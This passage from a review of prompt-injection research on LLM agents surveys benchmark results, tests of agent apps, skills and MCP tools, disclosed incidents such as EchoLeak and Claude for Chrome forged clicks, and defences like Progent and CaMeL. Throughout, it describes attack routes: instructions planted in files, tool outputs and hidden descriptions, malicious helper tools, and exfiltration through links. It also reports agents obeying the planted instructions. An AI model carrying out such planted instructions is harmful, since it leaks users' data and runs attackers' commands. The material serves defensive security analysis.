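The conclusion is plausible, but 13 models are too few to establish it. They come from nine developers, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon had more than one model in the contest. For the other six, the effect of the model family can't be separated from the effect of the individual model. Developers also differ in many other ways, including training data and model design, so a family effect does not show that training against injection is the cause.

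### Attacks that work on many models

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks carry over between models by trying 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario, on every model. Attacks carried over mainly from more robust models to weaker ones. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. Those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but succeeded 25–64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

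Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome good safety training exploits a more fundamental weakness that many models share. A simpler explanation is that the attacks that beat Opus come only from scenarios in which it failed, and those scenarios may be easier to attack on any model. Comparing the two sets of attacks within the same scenarios would distinguish these explanations.

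In either case, an attacker who practises on a weak model gains little against a strong one. Hofer and colleagues found a similar result when they optimised attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The attacks succeeded 22–36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The rerun also included the Arena's only comparison between versions of a model with and without reasoning. The attacks succeeded 30% of the time on the reasoning version of Kimi K2 and 35% on the non-reasoning version. The set included attacks that participants had developed against the reasoning version, so the comparison may slightly understate its advantage. But the two versions are separate releases, and differences in their training may explain the gap.

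### INFUSE

The Arena tested one turn of an agent's work, while *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested longer tasks, such as fixing or deploying software, in which the agent types commands into a terminal. The benchmark pairs 40 tasks with 56 attacks, whose goals include stealing data, corrupting it and gaining administrator access. The attack text appears where the agent would naturally find it, such as in a file name, a configuration file or a program's output.

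Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models on 41,824 attacked tasks, 26,220 of them with no defence. For each run, a language model judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions, and a program checked for concrete traces, such as a stolen file or a changed password. Without defences, the average attack success rate was 19.6% according to the judge and 15.4% according to the program. The table shows six of the models.

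| Model | Attack success, judge | Attack success, program | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 36.2% | 69.3% |

GPT-5 took the harmful action in at most 3% of attempts in the Arena, but attacks influenced it in about a quarter of INFUSE runs. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it often treated planted instructions as steps required by the user's task and carried them out alongside the real work. The contrast shows that a model can look resistant in one benchmark and vulnerable in another, but not that long tasks are more dangerous, because the tests also differ in their attacks, harness and definition of success.

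The lowest rate in INFUSE, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, comes from runs that a spending limit cut short, and the program found traces of a successful attack in 11.4% of that model's runs. The number of runs per model varied from 94 to 1,977, so the models did not all face the same tasks and attacks. People who checked a sample of the judge's decisions found that it tended to miss successful attacks, so the average of 19.6% may be too low.

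A model's capability was again a weak predictor of attack success. The correlation between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28, close to the Arena's figure. The plot leaves out three of the 19 models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which completed the most user tasks.

Nguyen and colleagues also took 456 attacks that had worked in their simple harness and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex, with the model and task unchanged. Only 22.4% worked again. Some of the others would probably have failed in the original harness too, because the attacks were selected for having succeeded once, and the Arena's organisers found that successful attacks don't always work again when rerun on the same model.

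### The attacker's goal

Benchmarks usually give the attacker a goal unrelated to the user's request, such as changing a password when the user asks about a payment. A model might learn to reject obviously unrelated instructions but still accept a small, harmful change to the user's task. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "near-target prompt injection" for attacks that attempt such a change. In the paper's example, a user asks for a workshop announcement based on some notes, and the attacker has planted an instruction in the notes to move the start time from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m.

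They tested six commercial models from 2026 and Meta-SecAlign-70B, the open model that Chen and colleagues trained to ignore instructions in data. Each model faced three kinds of attack while working on document tasks and AgentDojo tasks. Some attacks had fixed goals taken from existing benchmarks. Others had near-target goals, which were to make the result either wrong or harmful. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

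| Model | Documents: fixed | Documents: wrong | Documents: harmful | AgentDojo: fixed | AgentDojo: wrong | AgentDojo: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
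| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |

Most of these models seemed almost immune to attacks with fixed goals but failed far more often when the goals were near-target, even though the attacks were plain instructions not adapted to any model. Meta-SecAlign's results may reflect its training, since Chen and colleagues used training examples in which the planted instructions were unrelated to the user's request.

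The evidence is stronger for documents than for agents, because the same AI judge decided whether each document attack had worked. On AgentDojo, a near-target attack succeeded if the agent made the specified tool call, but a fixed-goal attack had to change the simulated environment as AgentDojo's original checks require. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the two success rates less comparable.

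Near-target attacks also require more knowledge and often do less damage. The software that wrote them had access to the user's request and a correct answer, which someone sending an unsolicited email usually would not. Some caused minor errors, such as scheduling a payment one day late. An attacker who can edit the document could often cause the same error with a false statement alone.

### Where the attack enters

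Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, placed identical attack text either in a tool's output or in its description. They ran 13 models on AgentDojo tasks and kept the harness, the attacker's goals and the scoring the same. On average, the change made little difference, with success rates of 37.5% for outputs and 31.5% for descriptions. For some models it made an enormous difference:

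| Model | Attack in the tool's output | Attack in the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order between the two entry points. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on half of all pairs on average, so a model's rank for one entry point was almost no help in predicting its rank for the other. Sakib and colleagues confirmed with a statistical model that the effect of the entry point depends on which model is attacked.

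Part of the difference may come from how much each agent sees, since an agent that never calls the tool receives only its description. The experiment also used one main style of attack text, and a different style might produce other reversals.

For most models, testing only tool outputs would have understated the overall risk only slightly. The median gap between a model's worse result and its result for tool outputs was 1.4 percentage points. The mean gap was 9.1 points, mostly because of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. Sakib and colleagues also predicted each model's weaker entry point from its results on other kinds of task. They were right in 76.9% of cases, although with only 13 models the confidence interval runs from about 60% to 92%.

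OpenAI's tests also show a gap in attack success between entry points. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), direct attacks through the chat succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, while indirect attacks through tools and outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time. Unlike Sakib and colleagues, OpenAI did not report using the same text in both places, so differences between the attacks may account for some of the gap.

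### How late the attack arrives

An agent may finish its work before it reaches the attacker's text. To measure this, Rashidi gave GPT-4o-mini 20 tasks that each needed three tool calls, and planted an instruction in the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool result. The overall success rate fell from 60% in the first position to 0% in the last two. Sorting the runs by what the agent encountered explains most of the fall:

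| Position of the attack | Obeyed | Reached but not obeyed | Never reached | Success rate among runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 12 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 57% |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% |

The agent usually stopped before reaching the attack when the attack was in the second position or later. The values in the last column also fall, but after the first row each is based on seven runs or fewer, too few to show that models become more resistant as a task goes on. The tasks needed only three calls, so the zeros at the fourth and fifth positions are weak evidence about agents whose work takes dozens of steps.

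Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the attack in any position. It resisted some attacks, but it often answered without calling the tools. A benchmark that counts both outcomes as successful defence would overstate how well the model resists attacks it reads.

The study gives inconsistent results on whether limiting the number of steps protects an agent. Its abstract reports that limits of three, five and seven steps made no difference, but its overview of the experiments gives success rates of 10%, 65% and 65%, respectively.

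### Attacks that adapt to the model

Hofer and colleagues tested automated attackers on 80 AgentDojo task pairs. In the more successful method, one language model writes an attack and revises it based on the agent's response, while another model scores each draft. These attacks succeeded about 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B. A second method, which uses the target model's internal calculations to search for effective strings of characters, succeeded about 24% of the time. Stating the attacker's goal directly worked about 25% of the time on Slack tasks, 20% on banking tasks, and almost never on office and travel tasks.

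GPT-5 was far more resistant, with a success rate of at most 4.7%. However, when Hofer and colleagues ran the search four times for attacks meant to work on many tasks, 30% of the task pairs were vulnerable to at least one of them. Attacks tailored to a single task had nearly the same average success rate, 4.5%, but succeeded at least once on only about 14% of pairs. Two methods with almost the same average can therefore pose quite different risks for a particular task.

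The strength of the attacking model also mattered. When the weaker GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as the attacker, the success rate of the widely usable attacks fell from 45.2% to 10.7% on Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 0.4% on GPT-5. GPT-5-mini also refused more often to write attacks. An attack success rate therefore depends on both the attacker and the target, and a score from 2025 may understate the risk to the same agent from attackers with newer models.

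### From correlations to causes

The rerun of the Arena's successful attacks is close to an experiment on the choice of model, because the models faced nearly the same attacks. Success rates ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. The set contains more attacks that had succeeded against weak models than against strong ones, which exaggerates the gap, but replacing Qwen with Opus would clearly have stopped many of them. The result does not show which property of Opus stopped them, because the two models differ in almost every way.

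Correlations with capability have this problem because no one assigned capability to the models at random. Capability could also be linked to both higher and lower vulnerability. A more capable agent is better at carrying out an attacker's instructions, as Debenedetti and colleagues suspected, but recent models are usually both more capable and better trained against injection. If these influences roughly cancel, the correlation will be near zero even if each is strong. This would fit the weak negative correlations in the Arena and INFUSE, but neither study tested it.

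Comparing models within a family removes some of the differences between developers. In INFUSE, attacks succeeded less often against the larger Llama model than the smaller one (22.0% vs. 29.9%), and the same was true for Gemma (13.8% vs. 18.7%). In Qwen2.5, they succeeded more often against the larger model (25.7% vs. 20.9%). One pair per family is too few to tell whether size has opposite effects across families or whether something else changed along with size.

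INFUSE also reports that models that took more steps on ordinary, unattacked tasks had higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.50. Among runs of the same model, however, the correlation between length and attack success was approximately zero. The higher rates must therefore come from some other difference between the models, rather than from longer work giving an attacker more chances, and shortening the tasks might not make these models safer.

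## Tests of deployed agents and reported incidents

Most benchmarks and competitions use agents that researchers built for the test. Other researchers examine the agent applications, tools and add-on packages that people install, or report individual flaws in commercial products.

### From an attacker's text to a dangerous operation

Testers of ordinary software look for a path from a source, where untrusted data enters a program, to a sink, an operation that can do damage, such as running a system command. If data can get from the source to the sink without passing an effective check, the program has a flaw. The same method works on an agent's tools, but an outside attacker usually cannot call those tools directly and has to get the model and the harness to call them.

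In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) formally define when an attacker can exploit a flawed tool through an agent. The agent builds a command from the user's request, the tool's instructions and content that the attacker controls. The attacker can exploit the tool through that agent only if some choice of content leads the agent to build a command that executes the attacker's code when run. If the model never calls the tool, or always replaces the attacker's value with a harmless one, the flaw is still in the code but the attacker cannot use it. A different model or harness changes how the command is built, so the same flaw may be exploitable in one agent and not in another.

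### Popular agent applications

In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) tested 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total. They searched GitHub for terms such as "AI agent" and chose applications that had at least 2,000 stars and could use several tools in one task. All 20 ran on GPT-5.1.

Their software first reads the tools' code to find those whose arguments can reach a dangerous operation. It then works backwards to find other tools that could supply those arguments. For example, one tool might download a file, a second save it and a third run it. Each step is ordinary, but together they can run text from a stranger's web page as a program. Next, a language model writes a request that leads the agent through the chain, and revises it until the agent completes the chain five times in a row. Finally, the software plants a harmful value in the user's message or in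 outside content, and checks whether it reaches the dangerous operation. If the model refuses, the software tries altered versions of the value.

This process confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 (82.74%) required more than one tool, so tests of single tools would have missed them. Wu and colleagues also cite *Mind Your Server* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), which found that an agent can leak private data when it combines tools for reading outside content, reading private data and communicating externally.

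| Dangerous operation | Flaws open to a malicious user | Flaws open through outside content |
|---|---|---|
| Running a system command | 82 | 39 |
| Running program code | 53 | 26 |
| Contacting a forbidden network address | 44 | 53 |
| Altering a database query | 29 | 16 |
| Running code in a page template | 17 | 6 |
| Total | 225 | 140 |

The flaws in the first column matter when the agent runs on someone else's server, because a person who runs one of these applications on their own computer gains little by attacking it. An outsider who controls something like a web page can exploit only the 140 flaws in the second column, 38% of the total.

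The tests also gave the attacker a lot of help. In a sample of 200 chains, even the first version of the request told the agent which steps to take, but the agent completed the chain in only 27% of runs. Revising the requests raised this to 95%. An attacker who plants text in a web page does not write the user's request, so these flaws may be much harder to reach in ordinary use.

GPT-5.1's refusals also stopped many attempts. Wu and colleagues took 100 of the confirmed flaws and found that the original harmful values worked in 18.2% of trials, compared with 88.6% for altered versions. The second figure is inflated because the sample contains only flaws that the software had already exploited. Without altered values, the software would have confirmed 132 flaws instead of 365. A developer who relied on the model's refusals would therefore have blocked the plainest attacks on most of these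 flaws without fixing the flaws.

### Flaws in agent skills

Li, Guo and colleagues collected all 48,682 skills in ClawHub, the largest public registry of these add-on packages, in March 2026. They looked for mistakes by honest authors, not for malicious skills.

The researchers' screening software flagged 848 skills in which the agent's input might reach an operation that runs commands or code. They reviewed every one by hand and confirmed the flaw in 315. Most of the other 533 flags were errors in the automated analysis.

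Skills can also inherit flaws from outside software packages. Among skills for which the researchers could determine the package versions, 49.6% used a version with a publicly known vulnerability. This share is a poor measure of exploitability, because only 47 of the 1,555 affected skills (3.0%) let the agent's input reach the vulnerable function. Many never loaded the vulnerable package when they ran. In a sandbox, the researchers exploited 21 of 22 flaws in the skills' own code and none of 14 in outside packages. They chose these cases to cover different types of flaw, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact rates.

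They then tested whether a working agent would trigger the flaws. They randomly selected 200 of the flagged skills, 88 in Python and 112 in JavaScript, and ran them with GPT-4o mini and a tool that executes shell commands. The attacker controlled only outside content, such as an email, and planted a harmless test command in it. In some trials the content also told the agent to pass the value on unchanged. The planted command ran with 97 of the 200 skills (48.5%).

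| What happened | Skills with a confirmed flaw | Skills without one |
|---|---|---|
| The command ran through the skill's own flaw | 10 | 0 |
| The command ran, but not through the skill's flaw | 31 | 56 |
| The input reached the operation, but missing software stopped it | 13 | 5 |
| A check in the skill blocked the input | 3 | 15 |
| The agent's input did not reach the operation | 13 | 54 |
| Total | 70 | 130 |

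More than half of the 97 successes involved skills with no confirmed flaw. In 95 of the 97, the agent had copied the attacker's text into its command line, and the shell executed it before the skill started. The main weakness was therefore how the harness ran commands.

A second test supports this. When the researchers repeated the 97 successful attacks with the same shell tool, 92 (94.8%) worked again. They then replaced the shell tool with one that starts a program directly and passes its arguments as plain text. Only 10 attacks (10.3%) still worked, all against skills with a confirmed flaw. The model and the skills were the same in both runs, so the change of tool explains the drop.

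The attack's success also depended on how the model handled the attacker's text. In a pilot study with 18 skills, GPT-4o mini tended to rewrite values such as city names, and the attack failed in all nine trials with such values. It passed on web addresses and dates unchanged. An explicit instruction in the planted content could overcome the rewriting. GPT-4o refused to pass on values that were recognisably code, even when instructed to, but a model has less reason to refuse a value that looks like an ordinary argument.

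The 48.5% comes from a sample of the 1.7% of the registry that the software had flagged, so it is not the share of all skills that an attacker could exploit. Both models are from 2024, and a current model might copy less of the attacker's text into its commands. The finding about the shell probably holds more widely, because it depends only on a model that copies the text and a tool that interprets it.

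### Tools tested without a model

In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) sent hostile arguments directly to tools, without using a model. They started with 13,875 records of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, kept Python or JavaScript projects with at least ten GitHub stars, and ended up with 273 servers on which at least one call succeeded. Many others failed to start or needed a login or another service, so the sample probably contains too few tools that connect to private accounts, where a theft would matter most.

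ToFu uses a tool's description to work out what the tool should accept. For example, if the description limits a tool to files in one folder and a hostile argument makes it open a file elsewhere, ToFu reports a flaw. After manual review, the researchers counted 253 flaws in 118 of the 273 servers (43%).

The flaws vary greatly in severity. In 115 cases the tool returned hostile text without making it safe to display, and in 58 it let such text create misleading log entries. Another 64 flaws gave access to files outside the permitted area, and only three allowed an attacker to run system commands. Four servers disrupted the research by interfering with the test computer, and one of them deleted files outside its workspace.

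Ananto and colleagues say a tool should never trust its arguments merely because a model wrote them. They showed that six harnesses would run a tool call that the model had only repeated from text it received. The harnesses checked that the output was formatted as a call, which does not establish where the call came from. The demonstration concerns the harnesses, and a model trained to ignore instructions in outside content might not repeat such text.

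An attack could therefore do damage through any of the 118 servers if an agent passed on the right argument. Ananto and colleagues also ran a rival program, VIPER-MCP, which analyses code for three types of flaw and then has an agent try to exploit them. On the same 273 servers, its analysis flagged 48, and its agent confirmed an exploit in 11. Four of those 11 involved tools meant to run any code they receive, which ToFu does not count as a flaw.

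On one server, both programs identified a tool that would contact forbidden network addresses, but VIPER-MCP's agent called it only with a harmless public address, so the flaw went unconfirmed. A different model or a more persistent attacker might have supplied a dangerous address, so more than 11 servers may be exploitable.

### Malicious tools among legitimate ones

A tool with no flaws can still be exposed to attack by another tool in the same agent. In *Les Dissonances*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues assume that the user or developer has already installed a malicious tool. Its description presents it as a helper for a legitimate tool, such as an error checker for a stock data tool. The agent then calls the malicious tool just before or after the legitimate one, which gives the attacker a chance to collect or alter data.

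The researchers collected 281 tools from two popular agent toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and could test 66 after leaving out those that needed a paid account or a complicated setup. They got agents based on GPT-4o to use a malicious helper alongside 50 of the 66 tools. They collected data in 48 cases and altered it in 45.

A tool counted as vulnerable if the attack worked at least once in five rounds with the helper placed before it or five with the helper placed after it. This rule is lenient, since an attack with an independent 10% chance per round would pass it 65% of the time over the ten rounds. Many of the attacks were much more reliable than that. Among the tools the researchers could attack, the median success rate was 100% for helpers that ran first, and 60% or 80%, depending on the toolkit, for helpers that ran afterwards. However, the researchers had revised weak helper descriptions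 up to three times.

The same LangChain helpers worked less often on two other models:

| Model | Helper runs first | Helper runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 57.9% | 21.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 25.9% | 13.5% |

Li, Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes a model more vulnerable, because the model can work out how the helper relates to the legitimate tool. The comparison is biased toward that conclusion, since GPT-4o wrote the malicious descriptions and the researchers tuned them on GPT-4o agents. Llama 4 Scout also often produced invalid tool calls, which explains some of its apparent resistance.

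Four existing defences made no clear difference in a test with ten of the tools. Some of them search a tool's output for instructions that do not belong there, so they find little when a helper's description fits the task. The results are evidence about how an agent chooses its tools more than about the 50 legitimate tools, whose developers could not have prevented the attack by fixing their own code.

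### Evidence from single incidents

Reports of single incidents rarely show how often an attack would work. An attack that succeeded once in 500 attempts and one that succeeded every time can produce the same report, because researchers usually publish the attempt that worked. Products that more researchers study tend to have more reports, so the number of reports about a product is a poor measure of its security.

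A single incident cannot establish which factor mattered most, because a typical theft depends on the model, the tools and the harness, and changing any one of them might have prevented it. If a fix works, that change was sufficient, but other changes might have worked as well or better.

All four cases below are demonstrations by researchers, not criminal thefts. They differ in which part of the agent failed and how fully the developer had fixed it.

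### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's documents and messages. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in a real attack.

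In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended version of a familiar attack and an example of the lethal trifecta. In such attacks, the attacker's instructions enter the model's context and lead the model to retrieve private data and put it in a link's address. The data usually reaches the attacker's server when someone opens the link, but EchoLeak did not require a click. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Copilot could send the data out automatically, so the user had no chance to approve or reject the transfer.

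Microsoft distinguishes between injections that can bias a summariser's output and injections that can make an agent take an action. The distinction is less clear for EchoLeak if the leak works through a link, because the text of the answer then carries the data out.

Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so users did not have to install anything. This protected everyone at once but makes the case hard to learn from, because outsiders cannot rerun the attack on the old and new versions to see which change stopped it.

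### Secrets in Claude Code's automated workflow

In 2026, Microsoft security researchers found a flaw in the version of Anthropic's Claude Code that runs automatically on GitHub projects. An attacker could put instructions in an issue or a proposed code change, and the agent would read them while processing it. HEAL Security reports that the researchers' text presented the task as a compliance review and did not trigger Claude's safety filters.

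VPNCentral's *Microsoft Warns Claude Code GitHub Action Could Leak CI/CD Secrets* explains that the agent's command tool removed secrets from the environment it ran commands in, but its file-reading tool could open system files that still contained them. A stolen key could have let an attacker impersonate the workflow or get further into connected systems.

The model followed instructions planted by a stranger, but it could obtain the secret only because one tool lacked a protection that another had. Giving both tools that protection would keep the secret safe from this attack even if the model still obeyed the planted instructions. Automation also contributed, since a workflow that starts by itself may have nobody watching each call. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.128, released on 5 May 2026.

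### Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome

In July 2026 Manifold Security reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The attack comes from another browser extension that the user has installed and that can alter Claude's website. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that Claude for Chrome starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but does not check that the click is real. The other extension can forge the click and make Claude read the user's email, documents or calendar.

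The model need not make a mistake here, because the harness mistakenly presents the task to it as the user's request. Training the model to ignore instructions in web pages would therefore not help.

In the default mode, the user must approve the forged task before it runs, but with "Act without asking" switched on, it runs immediately (The Hacker News, 2026). The default mode is still imperfect protection. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* points out that the user may see only a normal-looking permission request. Approval settings also complicated the comparison of harnesses in the package-installation tests.

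In May, after an earlier flaw, Anthropic had restricted other extensions to requesting a fixed set of tasks instead of arbitrary ones. This limited the possible damage but did not add a check on who was making the request. The forged clicks still worked in the version current on 14 July, when The Hacker News reported that no patch was available.

### Hidden instructions in Azure DevOps

Microsoft's Azure DevOps is a service for managing software projects, and its official MCP server lets coding agents work with it. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes an attack by someone with access to one project. The attacker proposes a code change whose description contains instructions that the agent receives but the website does not display. When a developer asks the agent to review the change, it works with that developer's permissions.

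In the researchers' demonstration, the agent opened a pipeline in another project that the attacker could not access. It then retrieved confidential pages from that project's wiki and posted them in a comment on the attacker's proposal. A single service gave the agent private data, the attacker's text and a way to send data out. Checking the developer's permissions before each call would not have stopped the attack, because the developer was allowed to do all of these things.

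Microsoft had already introduced a defence called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. The tools that returned wiki and pipeline content used it, but the tool that returned descriptions of code changes did not. The researchers noted that spotlighting makes such attacks harder without ruling them out, so it might not have stopped this attack. Microsoft acknowledged and triaged the report, but Underhill mentions no fix.

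Underhill adds that the agent's actions looked authorised because it used the developer's real permissions. If a criminal used the same method, the company's records might show only a developer reading a wiki and commenting on a code change. The lack of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that none have happened.

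## Trials that take a factor away

Incidents rarely show which factor mattered most, but a defence can serve as an experiment. If an attack stops working after developers remove one permission and change nothing else, that permission mattered in that setting. Replacing the shell tool in the study of agent skills was one such trial, and so was adding the check that intercepted package installations.

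### Limiting tools to the task

AgentDojo came with an early defence called the tool filter. Before the agent starts work, a language model lists the tools that the user's task needs, and the harness removes the others.

The filter fails when the attack needs the same tool as the task. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks a banking agent to read a landlord's notice and update the rent payment. Text planted in the notice tells the agent to redirect a different scheduled payment to the attacker, using the same tool with different arguments. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, calculated that even a perfect list of tool names would leave 99 of 609 AgentDojo attacks (16%) possible.

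*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore also limits the arguments of tool calls. For instance, a rule might let the agent send Slack messages only to Alice. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary software checks every call against the rules, and a logic solver checks every proposed change. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, but any change that adds a permission needs approval.

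On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Utility fell from 79.4% to 76.3% without an attack and rose from 54.0% to 61.3% under attack, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). Utility can rise under attack because the agent receives an error when Progent blocks a call and can then return to the user's task. On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

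Shi and colleagues also varied the agent's model, so this is one of the few trials that test different models with different privileges. GPT-4o wrote the rules in every case.

| Agent's model | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

Progent lowered the attack success rate by 93–97% for each model, but that was a drop of 39 percentage points for GPT-4o and only 4.5 for Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Either a more resistant model or tighter permissions would have prevented most of the attacks on GPT-4o, so it makes little sense to single out the model's low resistance or its loose permissions as the real cause.

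Progent does not stop attacks that change only what the agent writes. Shi and colleagues also left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, arguing that an attacker who controls the hotel's information could simply falsify it. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reran Progent on 629 AgentDojo attacks. Progent let through 20 more attacks than SecureClaw did, so its attack success rate was at least 3.2%. In the same run, Progent completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks.

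Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, limit agents that use real services such as Gmail and Slack. These services group their operations into scopes, which are the permissions an outside program can request. Several scopes may cover the same operation, as they do for 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar. Given the agent's planned calls, MiniScope chooses scopes to

minimise Σᵥ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ, so that the chosen scopes cover every planned call,

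where *x*ᵥ is 1 if the agent gets scope *v* and 0 if not, and the cost is the number of operations the scope permits. The user approves any new scope, and software blocks calls outside the approved ones. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes instead, proprietary models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether the best solution is unique. Two sets of scopes with the same cost may still allow quite different harms.

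Zhu and colleagues measured the size of MiniScope's permissions, its speed and the effort it requires from users, so their results can't be compared with Progent's attack success rates. MiniScope added 1–6% to the agent's running time. The main harm it doesn't prevent is misuse within an approved scope. For example, if a user lets an assistant send mail, MiniScope will not stop a stranger's email from changing the recipient.

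### Fixing the plan and tracking data

Other defences set the agent's actions before it reads anything untrusted. Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues catalogued such design patterns in 2025. In plan-then-execute, the agent commits to a sequence of steps at the start. In the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans without seeing untrusted text, while a second reads that text but cannot call tools.

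CaMeL, a 2025 system, builds on both ideas. A planning model turns the user's request into a short program. For the email assistant, the program might search the mailbox, have the second model extract the meeting date, and send that date to Dana. A stranger's email can change the date but cannot add a step. CaMeL also records where each value came from and checks that record against a security policy before making a tool call, so it can refuse to send private data to an address taken from an email.

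*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) comes close to testing these parts separately. Its attacks corrupt the data an agent relies on and can work without changing the agent's plan.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Plan-then-execute (IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| Dual-LLM (CaMeL without data tracking) | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with data tracking | 23.1% |
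| CaMeL with strict data tracking | 0% |

A fixed plan alone did little, as expected when the attack doesn't change the plan. Isolating untrusted text helped more, but some attacks still got the second model to extract the wrong value. All the attacks were stopped only by strict tracking, which also follows indirect influence, such as untrusted data determining whether a step runs. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real deployments. IsolateGPT and CaMeL are different systems, so only the last three rows show the effect of a single change.

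CaMeL lowers utility by very different amounts in different tests. In the *SecureClaw* rerun, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). When Sharma and colleagues ran the same 97 tasks with and without CaMeL, it lowered completion from 86.6% to 64.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 77.3% to 73.2% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The model and the way each team adapted CaMeL to the benchmark may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results.

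The rent task suggests one reason the defense can stop agents from completing legitimate tasks. CaMeL blocked the correct new amount as well as the incorrect ones, probably because the amount came from the landlord's notice, which an attacker could have written. Blocking amounts taken from the notice protects the account but also prevents the agent from doing what the user asked.

### Asking for approval

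Zhu and colleagues describe four approval patterns in current products. The harness may require the user's approval before every call, only before risky calls, once when the user connects a service, or never. More frequent requests give the user more chances to catch an attack but also make it more tempting to approve without reading.

The trials so far provide more evidence on how often agents would ask for approval than on how well people answer. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use with MiniScope and found confirmation rates of 18–60%, depending on the type of user. With Progent, only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo added a permission and so needed approval.

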